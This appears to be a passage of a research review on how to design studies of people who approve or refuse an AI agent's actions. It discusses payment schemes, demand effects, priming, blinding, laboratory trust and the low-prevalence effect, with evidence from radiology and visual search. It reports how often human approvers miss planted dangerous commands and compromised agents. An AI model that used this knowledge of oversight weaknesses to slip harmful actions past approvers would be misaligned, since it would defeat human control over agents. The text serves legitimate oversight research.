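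Accountability appeals to researchers because it is inexpensive to create: they can tell participants that someone will go through their decisions with them afterwards. Wilkins tested this with 40 people who played a simulation alongside an automated partner, without an experimenter standing over them as in the earlier studies. Half expected an interview, and the other half were told that nobody was collecting data. The two groups shared resources differently and got different scores, but they gave similar ratings for their workload and their readiness to justify themselves. The comparison doesn't isolate accountability, because the second group also believed that nobody was recording them. It is also unclear how long the effect lasts, which matters because an approver at work has to stay careful for months.

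### Refusing at no cost

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, show what can happen when refusing carries no penalty. They studied manipulative websites, which use tricks such as pre-ticked boxes or confusing wording to get people to share data or spend money. Twenty-two participants, paid $25 an hour, each worked through 16 tasks, such as buying a product or posting a comment, during a video call of about an hour. They did eight tasks themselves and in the other eight supervised Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites on a person's behalf.

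The personal details were fictional and the agent's work was a recording. Participants approved the agent's actions by letting the video run, and could skip the task if they disagreed. Participants who skipped did not miss out on a purchase, because no real purchase was involved.

Tang and colleagues report that people were less likely to fall for the tricks under supervision in 14 of the 16 tasks. Their own figures show an improvement in ten. In four tasks everyone avoided the trick with or without an agent, and in two tasks supervisors did worse. The first four rows below show some of the larger improvements, and the last row shows one of the two tasks in which supervisors did worse:

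| Trick | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Box ticked in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Extra item slipped into the basket | 70% | 100% |
| Demand for unnecessary disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Average avoidance across all 16 tasks rose from 72% to about 85%. Each rate for a single task is based on about 11 people, so the result for any one task could be mostly luck.

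Supervisors avoided more manipulation than people working alone, but they reported noticing less of it. They said they had noticed nothing manipulative in 66% of their answers, compared with 59% for people working alone. Tang and colleagues attribute the higher avoidance to caution. Participants often stopped a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, and so avoided tricks they had never identified. In signal detection terms, supervisors had a lower threshold for stopping and may also have been less sensitive to manipulation.

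Someone who used the same strategy at home, abandoning a purchase whenever the agent skipped the small print, would go without a lot of purchases. She might put up with that for a week and then start letting the agent carry on. The study can't measure how often participants would wrongly abandon an ordinary task, because every task contained a trick. Participants also had fewer options than a real user, who could untick the box herself and let the agent continue.

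One participant said they would not let an agent do the shopping "because it's my money", although the money in the study was not theirs. Some people evidently imagine the consequences well enough to act on them, so researchers cannot assume that participants feel no loss when their own money is not at stake. The felt loss probably varies between participants, which is another reason why the same study can include people who approve everything and people who stop at the first surprise.

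### What the fee rewards

Researchers can put some of the missing consequences back by paying for good decisions. The details matter a great deal. The table applies the threshold formula to an approver with a d′ of 2 who sees one dangerous request in ten and cares only about money:

| Payment | β | Most profitable behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | Undefined | Any answers at all, given quickly |
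| 10 cents for each action the agent completes | None, as refusing never pays | Approve everything |
| $1 for each catch | 0 | Refuse everything |
| 10 cents off for each false refusal | Infinite | Approve everything |
| $1 for each catch, 10 cents off for each false refusal | 0.9 | Catch 85%, falsely refuse 17% |
| $1 for each catch, $1 off for each false refusal | 9 | Catch 46%, falsely refuse 1.8% |

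Paying approvers for each completed task raises their threshold for refusing a request, and it resembles many real jobs, where people get credit for what they finish. A bonus for catching unsafe requests lowers the threshold, and a penalty for false refusals raises it again. Only a scheme that ties pay to both missed unsafe requests and false refusals gives approvers a reason to distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones.

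However, researchers who pay this way partly choose the catch rate they are about to measure. The penalty differs by 90 cents between the last two rows of the table, and the best catch rate falls from 85% to 46%. Researchers could defend their choice if they based the ratio of the losses on a real workplace, for instance by asking how many hours a team loses to a false refusal and how many to an incident. Otherwise, they can test several ratios and report sensitivity, which in the model does not depend on the payments. Real participants' catch rates will probably change less than the table suggests, since people usually adjust their thresholds too little.

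Bonuses for catches also reveal what the study measures. A participant who earns a dollar for each dangerous command they catch knows that there are dangerous commands and that the researchers are counting them. The researchers also have to decide which commands earn the dollar, so when experts disagree about what is risky, participants learn the researchers' opinion from the payments.

Of the four agent studies compared earlier, only scalex.dev's browser game penalized either error. The penalty, a short freeze, imitates the effect of a false refusal at work fairly well, since a false refusal usually wastes time, but it imitates the effect of a miss poorly.

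A flat fee gives participants an incentive to finish quickly. Yan paid $10 for a session of about 11 minutes, or roughly $55 an hour, but a participant who clicked through in five minutes would have earned $120 an hour. Paying by the hour, as Tang and colleagues did, removes that incentive. Online panels discourage rushing by letting researchers reject poor submissions and exclude people with a record of them. This gives participants a reason to look careful, and the easiest way to do that on an approval screen is to refuse something occasionally.

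When participants rush by approving prompts, the measured catch rate falls. In scalex.dev's game, which didn't pay players, 7% of players approved every prompt and the average player caught 66% of the threats. If those 7% saw as many threats as everyone else, the other players caught about 71%. Researchers would do better to report the catch rate with and without people who approve everything than to drop them as bad data. Some users of real agents also approve everything, so an approval study that excludes such people leaves out part of the behavior it was supposed to measure.

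Participants who ask a chatbot for the answer raise the measured catch rate instead of lowering it. On the commands in Anthropic's study, human testers caught 13.6% and an automatic classifier caught 89%. If one tester in ten had secretly used a model as good as that classifier, the measured rate would have been about 21%, and more than a third of the catches credited to humans would have come from the model. The two errors can also offset each other. In a sample with a true catch rate of 50%, one person in ten who approves everything and one in ten who relies on such a model would together produce a measured rate of 49%. Decision times can expose people who approve everything, but chatbot users are harder to detect because consulting a chatbot can take as long as thinking. Companies might also want to know how people decide with a chatbot available, as many approvers do at work, but then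 researchers should provide it openly and record its use.

### Whether larger sums help

If small payments distort behaviour, large ones might make people behave as they do when the stakes are real. Economists and psychologists have argued about this for decades. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 experiments that varied how much participants could earn by performing well. The most common result was no change in average performance.

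Where money did help, the task usually needed extra effort. In one experiment, people had to remember the controls that accountants look for in an audit. Those paid a flat fee recalled 9.8 items, and those paid per item recalled 12.0. When they only had to recognise items they had seen before, how they were paid made almost no difference (15.8 against 16.3). An earlier review by Bonner, Young and Hastie, which Camerer and Hogarth summarise, found that money often helped with vigilance and detection tasks, such as spotting typing errors, but essentially never with problem-solving.

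An approval decision involves both kinds of task. The approver has to read the request, which takes diligence, and work out what it would do, which can be hard. On this evidence, payment should raise the catch rate for commands that anyone would recognise as dangerous if they read them. It should do much less for a script whose harm depends on a file created six steps earlier. An approval study with obvious dangers and a flat fee is therefore the kind most likely to underestimate the catch rate.

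Payment sometimes made people's judgments less accurate. In one experiment, researchers asked participants to predict which students had won honours and gave them a formula that was right 70% of the time. Unpaid participants mostly followed it and got 66% right. Those who earned ten cents for each correct answer tried to outdo the formula and got 63% right. Similarly, if an approver sees a good classifier's recommendation beside each request, a bonus might lead her to overrule it more often than she should.

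The 74 experiments are not a random sample, and Camerer and Hogarth ask readers to treat their review as an informed essay. Two of their observations are still relevant to approval studies. Going from no performance pay to a little made a difference more often than going from a little to a lot, so even researchers with small budgets may benefit from offering it. Payment also often reduced the variation between people even when the average did not change, so a study might need fewer participants to detect a difference between two screens.

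Their review left open whether very large sums would have a greater effect. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 1,236 university students in Nairobi, where a research budget goes further. Each student answered two questions for a flat payment, then two of another type for a bonus of $1.30 in some sessions and $130 in others. The larger bonus exceeded the median student's monthly income.

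The students spent about 40% longer on each question when $130 was at stake, but in five of the six tasks they made errors about as often as the students with the small bonus. Even with the large bonus, their error rates ranged from 40% to 90%. The exception was the sixth task, a pair of trick questions on which most people's first answer is wrong and getting the right one is mostly a matter of thinking again. Sixty-eight economists and economics students had predicted that performance would improve by about a quarter at each step up in pay.

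One of the tasks closely resembles what an approver does when a monitor raises an alarm. Participants estimate how likely a woman with a positive test result is to have a disease, given that one woman in 100 has it and that the test detects 80% of cases and wrongly flags 9.6% of healthy women. The answer is about 8%, because healthy women are so numerous that most positive results come from them. When dangerous actions are rare, an approver needs to make the same kind of estimate about whether an action flagged by a classifier is dangerous. Across all levels of pay, 11% of the answers to such questions were roughly right, and most were far too high. If approvers make the same mistake, they will refuse too many flagged actions, and raising the stakes won't correct it.

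Changing how the question was presented helped far more than money. When Enke and colleagues put the same kind of problem in whole numbers with a diagram, 26% of answers were roughly right. In a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over, 14% of answers were correct when the cards showed numbers and colours, and 57% when they showed the ages and drinks of people in a bar. This fits Hossain and colleagues' finding that better information on approval screens was associated with many more catches, although nobody earned anything.

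In these experiments, each student answered four questions in about an hour, and none had to stay alert through 50 harmless prompts. The experiments therefore provide little evidence on lapses of attention, which is where approval studies need it most and where the older reviews found that pay does help. Large payments seem to make people work longer and harder. Whether this improves the catch rate depends on whether the approver was missing things for lack of effort.

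### What money cannot reproduce

A well-designed payment scheme can make refusals cost participants money, set the relative penalties for wrongly approving and wrongly refusing, and give people a reason to keep reading, but it cannot make the loss large. Researchers can at most withhold what they promised, so a participant on a $25 fee risks $25, while an approver at work may be risking a customer database. Multiplying a bonus by 100 would not make the stakes equal, because few budgets allow it and because failing to win a prize is different from causing damage.

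Reputational stakes are easier to imitate, but only partly. Participants may have to explain their decisions in an interview afterwards, but the interviewer is not a colleague and has no say in their promotion. *Check the box!*, a study of people who select job applicants with the help of AI, distinguishes accountability, the obligation to justify a decision to others, from responsibility, which people can take on themselves for a task. A researcher can impose accountability for an hour. Responsibility is closer to what the careful pilots reported, and no one knows how to create it through instructions.

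Approvers at work, however, do not always feel the full consequences of a mistake. People who share a task tend to feel less responsible for it, and *Check the box!* notes that this also happens when they share it with an automated system. Tang and colleagues add that no one has settled in advance whether users, developers or the companies that deploy an agent are responsible for its unsafe actions. An employee who approves a harmful command on her employer's server may lose little if the company absorbs the damage and everyone blames the agent. A laboratory study with invented files could therefore resemble her situation more closely than it appears to. The same study's results would apply poorly to a freelancer working on her only copy of a client's project, because she has more to lose.

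Responsibility for one's own data is the hardest to recreate, because people can decline to put it at risk. Three people left the banking study when they read the consent form, citing the security of their banking data. Five more said they could not remember their passwords or the answers to their security questions, though Schechter and colleagues wondered whether some were uncomfortable about logging in. Asking for real accounts makes the stakes realistic, but the study loses some of the people who would have guarded those accounts most carefully.

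## Knowing that one is being studied

A customer who logs in to her own bank account for a study has real money at stake, but she knows it is a study. That knowledge can change her decisions in four ways, which researchers often conflate. She may take more care because someone is watching. She may guess what the researchers hope to find and act to confirm it, which is a demand effect. The instructions may have made her think about danger, which psychologists call priming. Or she may assume that researchers would never let anything harmful happen.

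| What the participant believes | Likely effect on the catch rate | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is judging how carefully I approve | Up | She reads more closely and refuses more readily |
| The researchers want a certain answer | Up or down, depending on her guess | She moves her threshold to suit them |
| There is something dangerous here to find | Up | She looks for it and expects it to be common |
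| Nothing here can do any harm | Down | A miss costs nothing, so she has little reason to read or refuse |

These effects can cancel out. Suppose an approver with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.5 and a threshold of 2 catches 31% of dangerous actions at work. In a study, to use invented numbers, being watched lowers her threshold by 0.3, guessing that the researchers want refusals lowers it by another 0.2, and trusting the laboratory raises it by 0.5. She still catches 31%, so the study's estimate is right by luck. If the researchers then hide their purpose, the 0.2 reduction disappears, her threshold rises to 2.2 and she catches 24%. Removing one source of error has made the estimate worse, so researchers benefit from knowing roughly how large each effect is.

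### Being watched

The Hawthorne effect is a change in behaviour that comes from taking part in research, especially from being observed. It is named after a telephone factory near Chicago, where output rose between 1924 and 1933 among workers whom managers supervised closely as part of a research programme.

McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, found 19 studies designed to measure the effect, all but one of them in the health sciences. Twelve found statistically significant evidence of it. In the eight studies of people who were observed or knew they were being studied, the odds of the behaviour in question were 1.21 times as high as they would otherwise have been, with a 95% interval from 1.03 to 1.41. An effect of that size would raise a catch rate of 11.5% to 13.6%, a difference too small to be much of a concern.

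The results behind this average varied so much that McCambridge and colleagues doubted there was a single Hawthorne effect, and thought the size probably depended on what people were doing. Some of the reported effects may also come from weak study designs. *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues, 2022) pooled 15 later studies and found an odds ratio of 1.41. The ratio was 1.79 in the seven weaker studies and 1.04 in the eight better ones, where the effect could easily be due to chance.

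Hand hygiene in hospitals shows a much larger effect, which is unusually easy to measure because electronic dispensers keep counting after the observer leaves. In *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (2014), researchers recorded every use of soap and hand rub in two hospital units for eight months and tracked the movements of the hygiene auditors. Dispensers within sight of an auditor averaged 3.75 uses an hour, compared with 1.48 for dispensers out of sight at the same time and 1.07 for the visible dispensers the week before. The rate was 1.50 in the few minutes before the auditors arrived, so people were responding to the auditors rather than to a busy time of day. The auditors made no significant difference inside patient rooms.

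Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, used similar dispensers to estimate how often staff would have cleaned their hands without an observer present. A trained student in a German intensive care unit saw staff clean their hands on 70% of the occasions that called for it. Rahe and colleagues reduced this by roughly a quarter to estimate an unobserved rate of about 53%. However, their hourly averages, 3.9 dispenser uses per patient under observation and 2.6 on other days, imply a reduction of a third, to about 47%. The improvement disappeared as soon as the student left. It also depended on who was observing, as a well-known hygiene specialist had recorded rates of 80% to 85% in the same unit over the years.

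These numbers don't carry over directly to approval gates. Nurses know what a hygiene auditor is checking and how to do it, so they only have to remember. An approver also has to recognise the dangerous command. Being watched won't teach her what a script does, though it might well make her read a prompt she would otherwise have clicked through.

Being watched could make participants less careful rather than more if the study hides its purpose. People who feel watched presumably work harder at whatever they think is being judged. If the testers in Anthropic's blinded study assumed they were being judged on their code or their speed, being watched gave them a reason to hurry through the permission prompts.

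### Guessing what the researchers want

A demand effect occurs only if a participant guesses the researchers' aim, wants to help and knows how. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), which summarises this research, notes that guessing the aim does not always change behaviour, citing an experiment with over 12,000 participants in which telling people the hypothesis left the measured effects unchanged. But approval studies may be more vulnerable than most, because anyone who thinks the researchers want careful approvers knows to refuse more often.

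Researchers can't see what each participant has guessed. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, get around this by creating demand on purpose, in both directions. They tell one group that they expect people who read these instructions to do more of something than they normally would, and tell another group that they expect less. If a is the average behaviour with no wish to please the researchers, and a⁻ and a⁺ are the averages in the groups pushed down and up, then

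a⁻ ≤ a ≤ a⁺.

This holds under three conditions. Participants must not, on the whole, do the opposite of what the researchers seem to want. The explicit message must be stronger than any hint already in the study. And the message must change only what participants believe the researchers want, not the task itself.

De Quidt and colleagues tried this with about 19,000 people on 11 standard tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger or making a risky investment. The gap between the two groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations, and 0.6 when the researchers used a stronger message, telling people they would "do us a favor" by doing more or less. When the same people did a task before and after the stronger message, about 65% changed their behavior in the direction requested, 30% did not change and 5% changed in the opposite direction.

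Real money gave limited protection against this. People playing for money responded to the messages about as strongly as people making hypothetical choices, although paying for performance in a dull typing task did weaken the response to the stronger message.

For a single yes-or-no decision with a catch rate near 50%, 0.13 standard deviations is about 6.5 percentage points and 0.6 is about 30. These figures are a rough guide, but none of the 11 tasks involved spotting danger.

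In an approval study, the message could say: "We expect people who read these instructions to refuse more requests than they normally would." It should avoid the phrase "dangerous requests", because a mention of danger would prime participants and so break the third condition. Suppose that researchers compare an old approval screen with a new one, using six groups of 400 people who each decide on one dangerous request and several safe ones. All the numbers here are invented:

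| Message | Old screen: catch rate | Old screen: false refusals | New screen: catch rate | New screen: false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We expect fewer refusals | 41% | 6% | 60% | 7% |
| None | 48% | 9% | 66% | 9% |
| We expect more refusals | 56% | 13% | 71% | 12% |

Without demand effects, the catch rate would be between 41% and 56% on the old screen and between 60% and 71% on the new one. The messages changed how readily people refused but little else, since sensitivity stayed at about 1.3 on the old screen and just over 1.7 on the new one whichever message people read.

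When users read no message, the new screen does better by 18 points. Some of this could be a demand effect, because users who see an action's consequences spelled out may guess that the researchers care about consequences. The smallest possible advantage assumes that the new screen's users were trying to refuse more and the old screen's users were trying to refuse less. It is the new screen's lower bound minus the old screen's upper bound, or 60 − 56 = 4 points. The largest is 71 − 41 = 30 points. A less pessimistic check compares groups that read the same message, so that everyone has a similar idea of what the researchers want. The advantage is then 19 points among users who read the "fewer" message and 15 among those who read the "more" message, close to the original 18.

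Sampling error adds further uncertainty. With 400 people in each group, the worst-case advantage of 4 points has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the true advantage could be zero. Reducing the margin to 4 points would take nearly 1,200 people per group. De Quidt and colleagues found that researchers can recruit fewer people by giving the message to the same participants at the end and repeating the task, which produced similar bounds. This works less well with planted actions, because anyone who caught the first one will be looking for another.

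The method also doesn't suit a blinded study, because any message about refusals reveals what the researchers are measuring. It fits studies like the one by Hossain and colleagues, in which volunteers already knew their job was to approve or deny.

### Being told to look for danger

Priming works even on people who don't care what the researchers want. Someone who has just read the word "security" is thinking about security, and may then notice things she would otherwise have missed.

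The effect can be very large. *Less is More* (Braz and Aeberhard, 2022) reports an online experiment in which 150 people, most with at least three years of professional experience, reviewed code that contained vulnerabilities. Asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist, even one tailored to the vulnerabilities in that code, brought no significant further improvement. The reviewers seem to have already known enough to find the vulnerabilities but lacked a reason to look for them.

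*Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017) compared ten participants who were told to store users' passwords securely with ten who were not. In the first group, seven at least hashed the passwords, meaning that they scrambled them so that a thief could not simply read them. Nobody in the second group stored them securely, and several said that the task had not required security. Being in a study probably explains some of this, because people who take a task description literally in a laboratory might use more judgment with a real product. But some participants did not connect password storage with security at all, and a few realised that security might have been part of the task only when the closing survey asked about it.

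These two studies suggest a possible explanation for the gap between Anthropic's blinded testers (13.6%) and the players of scalex.dev's openly labelled game (66.3%). An eightfold difference in detection could more than account for this nearly fivefold gap, although the two groups also differed in many other ways.

Priming can also fail. In the banking study by Schechter and colleagues, a paragraph about password safety did not make role-players more careful. Participants may not take in the message. In *Are You Sure?*, one group saw a disclaimer about possible risks before they started, and only 24% of them noticed it. Only 8.6% reported or suspected anything unusual in the work of an agent that an attacker had compromised.

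Researchers can also prime participants by accident. In *Are You Sure?*, a questionnaire before the tasks asked participants how far they trusted AI, how often they double-checked its output and how confident they were of spotting problems. These questions could have drawn attention to the agent's reliability, which participants were not supposed to be thinking about. So few of them noticed anything that the questions can't have raised the catch rate much, but the effect might be larger in a study where more people notice problems. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of manipulative chatbots, avoided this risk by asking about trust in AI after the conversations.

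Whether priming participants to look for danger biases the catch rate depends on whom the study is meant to represent. An engineer who signs off changes to a payment system has been told to look for danger as part of her job, so an unprimed study would underestimate how much she catches. A primed study would greatly overestimate the catch rate of a developer who wants her tests to pass and hasn't been told to look for danger.

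### Trusting the laboratory

Sotirakopoulos and colleagues set out to replicate, with some changes to the design, earlier work on whether people obey browser warnings. Their research group, LERSSE, summarised the outcome in *The Lab Study Troubles* (2011) as "we found what we were not looking for". Participants' behaviour in the laboratory differed strongly from what they said they would do in similar situations in everyday life. When the researchers asked why, participants pointed to the laboratory and the security it offered.

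The participants' explanation that they ignored the warnings because they felt safe in the laboratory is plausible, but people would also say this if it weren't true. Someone who has clicked through a warning in front of a researcher may prefer that explanation to admitting that they never read warnings. Nobody observed these participants at home, so we can only compare what they did in the laboratory with what they said they would do elsewhere. Some would surely have ignored the same warnings on their own computers. The result shows that many participants attributed their behaviour to the laboratory setting, but not how many more of them would have obeyed the warnings elsewhere.

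At an approval gate, a participant who trusts the laboratory may recognise a dangerous command and still approve it because she has worked out that it can't hurt anyone. In most approval studies, she would be right. The researchers would count a miss even though she recognised the danger, so trust in the laboratory is also a problem of construct validity.

People who do many online studies know that researchers plant trick questions to see who is paying attention. Some may suspect that a command to wipe the disk is one of these and refuse it to protect their record on the platform. De Quidt and colleagues also mention that participants who are used to second-guessing what experimenters are after may not believe the instructions.

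### What blinding hides

Blinding addresses both participants' guesses about the study and the priming. The usual method is to give participants a cover task, which is real work that gives them a believable reason to be there and produces permission prompts as a side effect. Coding served as the cover task in Anthropic's study.

A good cover task hides which behaviour the researchers are measuring, that some of the requests are planted, and what result they expect, but participants still know they are in a study. They have signed a consent form, are being paid, and can see that the files belong to someone else. Blinding therefore removes effects that mostly raise the catch rate but leaves the belief that nothing can go wrong, which lowers it. This makes a blinded catch rate more likely to be too low than an unblinded one, though being watched could still raise or lower it.

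Making a task realistic does not remove participants' belief that they are being studied. Everyone who gave feedback on the platform behind *Are You Sure?* rated its tasks as at least somewhat realistic, but people can also find a flight simulator extremely realistic without fearing for their lives.

Researchers can check afterwards whether the blinding worked. They should start with an open question, such as "What do you think this study was about?", before asking about permission prompts, because mentioning prompts gives the answer away. De Quidt and colleagues asked participants what result the researchers wanted and what the hypothesis was, with a choice of two answers to each, and they acknowledge that demand effects may influence these answers too. *Are You Sure?* asked whether anything had seemed unusual, but that question measures whether participants noticed the attack, which they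 could do without knowing what the study was for.

Excluding participants who guessed the study's purpose can bias the results more than the guessing did. A planted command is itself a strong clue to that purpose, and the people who catch it are the most likely to pick up the clue. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 participants catch the command, and that afterwards 100 of those 200 say the study was about safety, as do 40 of the 800 who missed it. Excluding these 140 people lowers the catch rate from 20% to 11.6%, even if nobody suspected anything until the command appeared.

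A better check is to run a second group through the same session without the planted command and ask them the same question. If hardly any of them mention safety or permissions, the cover story worked until the command appeared. If many do, the instructions or the setting revealed the study's purpose.

### Do real users feel just as safe?

People at work also feel safe with AI systems, which is one reply to worries about laboratory trust. In the opening survey of *Are You Sure?*, 97.0% of participants reported moderate to high trust in AI systems to complete tasks accurately. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. These users have their own code to lose, but they behave as though they don't expect to lose it.

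The reply is partly right, but trust in a tool and trust in a laboratory involve different beliefs. A user who trusts her tool thinks that dangerous requests are rare, which lowers the expected prevalence in the threshold formula, while a participant who trusts the laboratory thinks that they don't matter, which lowers the cost of a miss. The earlier approver, with a d′ of 2, sees one dangerous request in ten and loses $90 for a miss and $10 for a false refusal. She catches 84% of dangerous requests. Her catch rate falls to 42% if trust in the tool makes her think that only one request in 100 is dangerous. It also falls to 42% if she still expects one in ten but trust in the laboratory shrinks the felt loss from a miss to about $8.

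Participants who know they are being studied may approve an agent's actions because they believe that no mistake can hurt them. A study of such participants could reproduce the rate at which trusting users catch mistakes and still be a poor guide to remedies. For example, a message that the agent has recently made serious mistakes should make trusting users more careful but have little effect on these participants.

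The two beliefs also lead to different behavior when the danger is obvious. A user who thinks destructive commands are rare will still stop when she reads one that would delete her database, but a participant who is certain that nothing will run has no reason to stop at any command. Laboratory trust should therefore distort results most for plainly dangerous commands, which are the kind Anthropic planted. If the testers never read the prompt, though, neither belief made much difference, and a user at home who never reads prompts would do no better.

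Real users also trust their agents more with some things than with others. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users often reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, but the 39% figure suggests that people who routinely approve single commands can still say no.

Researchers could measure laboratory trust directly by telling a random half of the participants, truthfully, that the agent is working on a disposable copy and cannot cause damage, and telling the other half nothing. If the informed half catches far fewer dangerous commands, the others must have thought some harm was possible. If both halves catch equally few, either everyone had already assumed the setting was safe or hardly anyone was reading the prompts. Decision times, and a question afterwards about what the command would have done, could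 help distinguish these two explanations.

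## How often dangerous actions appear

People who use an agent for real work probably see few dangerous requests. Participants in approval studies see many more, up to half of requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues. Researchers include so many because a safe request takes about as long to read as a dangerous one but doesn't help measure the catch rate, the share of dangerous requests that participants reject. To measure a catch rate near 50% to within five percentage points, researchers need about 385 decisions on dangerous requests. At 16 seconds a decision, participants would spend about three and a half hours in total if half the requests were dangerous, and about 170 hours if one in 100 were.

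Medical researchers also test people on targets that appear far more often than they do in practice. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that screening in North America finds three or four breast cancers per 1,000 women, while the standard laboratory search task has a target in half of its displays. The higher rate makes effects easier to test, according to *Radiology*, a Health Imaging news report on research with radiologists. But people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect, so studies that use the higher rate can underestimate how often people miss dangers in practice.

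### Searching for something rare

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for targets in pictures somewhat like airport baggage X-rays. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that participants missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

An approver who rarely sees dangerous commands might miss one for several reasons. She may read the whole command but need stronger evidence before rejecting it, which is a higher decision threshold in the signal detection model. She may approve it after the first few words because reading to the end rarely reveals a problem. Psychologists call this early quitting, and it appears in the model as lower sensitivity, since she can't tell a harmful ending from a harmless one without reading it. She may also be distracted, which lowers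 sensitivity too.

Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment with 20 young adults who looked for tools among pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Ten of them had to stand by their answers. The last two columns of the table follow from their average rates:

| Displays with a tool | Missed | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold |
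|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.74 | 2.46 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.73 | 2.85 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.73 | 3.24 |

Misses tripled while sensitivity stayed about the same, so the whole effect seems to come from a change in threshold. The threshold rose by 0.78, about three-quarters of the 1.04 given by the formula for the best threshold, which fits the earlier finding that people adjust too little. But these sensitivities are based on about seven, four and six false alarms, so a few more would have changed them noticeably.

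The other ten people could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Their miss rates were 8%, 19% and 27% before corrections, and 4%, 10% and 10% after. The remaining rise from 4% to 10% was not statistically significant, but with ten people that is weak evidence of no effect. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that people had often seen the tool but had already answered. They also found that people answered faster just before a miss than just before a find.

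Something similar surely happens at approval gates, where a user presses Enter and realises a second later what she has allowed. This is a miss only if she can no longer stop the command. An approval study that records only the first response will count it as a miss even if a real user could have interrupted the agent in time.

Haste is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because misses stayed fairly high when Wolfe and colleagues later penalised people for answering too fast. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) propose mind wandering as another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They gave 60 people 1,420 searches each, with a target in either 10% or 50% of them, and on a quarter of the searches asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect.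 The causal claim is less secure than the prevalence effect itself, because it relies on self-reports and researchers can't randomly assign mind wandering.

Feedback may also affect how often people miss rare targets. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, compared searches in which 80% or 20% of displays held a target. People who were told after each search whether they were right missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. Without feedback, the share missed did not reliably change, but false alarms increased when targets were rarer, as if people suspected they were overlooking something. However, studies by Fleck and Mitroff and by Dewis and colleagues also gave no feedback, and their participants still missed more of the rare targets, perhaps because those targets were rarer than Cox's.

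### The same mammograms in a clinic and a laboratory

These experiments mostly used students or members of the public and unimportant pictures. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested specialists at work. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the routine screening of a hospital practice with 14 radiologists. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where the prevalence was 50%.

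| | Clinic, about 1% cancer | Laboratory, 50% cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.37 | 1.79 |

Readers in the clinic missed 15 of the 50 cancers, and all six laboratory readers found seven of those. Misses differed significantly between the clinic and the laboratory, but false alarms did not.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the clinic, the radiologists thought they were reading a real patient's images, and each saw about eight of the planted cases, spread over months. In the laboratory, they knew they were in a study, read the cases in one sitting of about three hours, and could not affect anyone's treatment. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, so a lack of it can't explain the extra misses there. That is fair, but knowing that they were being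 tested and that there was something to find could have lowered the radiologists' miss rate in the laboratory. The 18-point gap is therefore better read as the overall difference between the laboratory and the clinic than as the effect of low prevalence alone.

Evans and colleagues concede that the ideal experiment is impossible. If half the cases in a clinic had cancer, its radiologists would notice at once, and a laboratory study with 1% prevalence would need thousands of healthy cases. But researchers who study approval gates can vary prevalence between randomly assigned groups who otherwise do the same task.

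### When accuracy does not change

Gur and colleagues did vary prevalence within a laboratory, in a radiology experiment published in 2003, and found no significant effect on accuracy. Their measure was the area under the ROC curve, which plots the catch rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case looks more suspicious to the reader than a randomly chosen healthy one. In the model with two equal bell curves it is

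area = Φ(d′/√2).

This formula doesn't include the threshold, so the approver with a d′ of 2 in the earlier example has an area of 0.92 whether she catches 84% or 10% of dangerous requests. Gur's readers could therefore have ranked cases equally well at every prevalence and still have been more willing to call a given case diseased when disease was common. In a 2008 reanalysis, Gur and colleagues found that readers' confidence ratings changed with prevalence in a way that fits a change of threshold.

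A company choosing how to supervise an agent needs to know how many dangerous actions people will refuse, so it should take little reassurance from an unchanged area under the ROC curve.

The threshold may not explain all the cancers missed in the clinic. If the radiologists had kept their laboratory sensitivity and differed only in being as reluctant to flag cases as they were at work, they would have missed about 17% of the cancers, not 30%. For the threshold to explain the rest, their true false alarm rate at work would have to be about 10%, which is barely consistent with chance variation in 50 healthy cases. Ending searches early or being tired would more easily explain the remaining misses.

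Changing only how often people expect a target seems to affect how they search more than what they find. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues gave 22 experienced radiologists the same 30 chest images, half of them abnormal, but led them to expect different numbers of abnormal ones. Those who expected more looked longer and at more places, but were no more accurate. Telling participants in an approval study that dangerous commands are rare may therefore do little to offset the effect of planting many of them.

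### Silent defects after a visible failure

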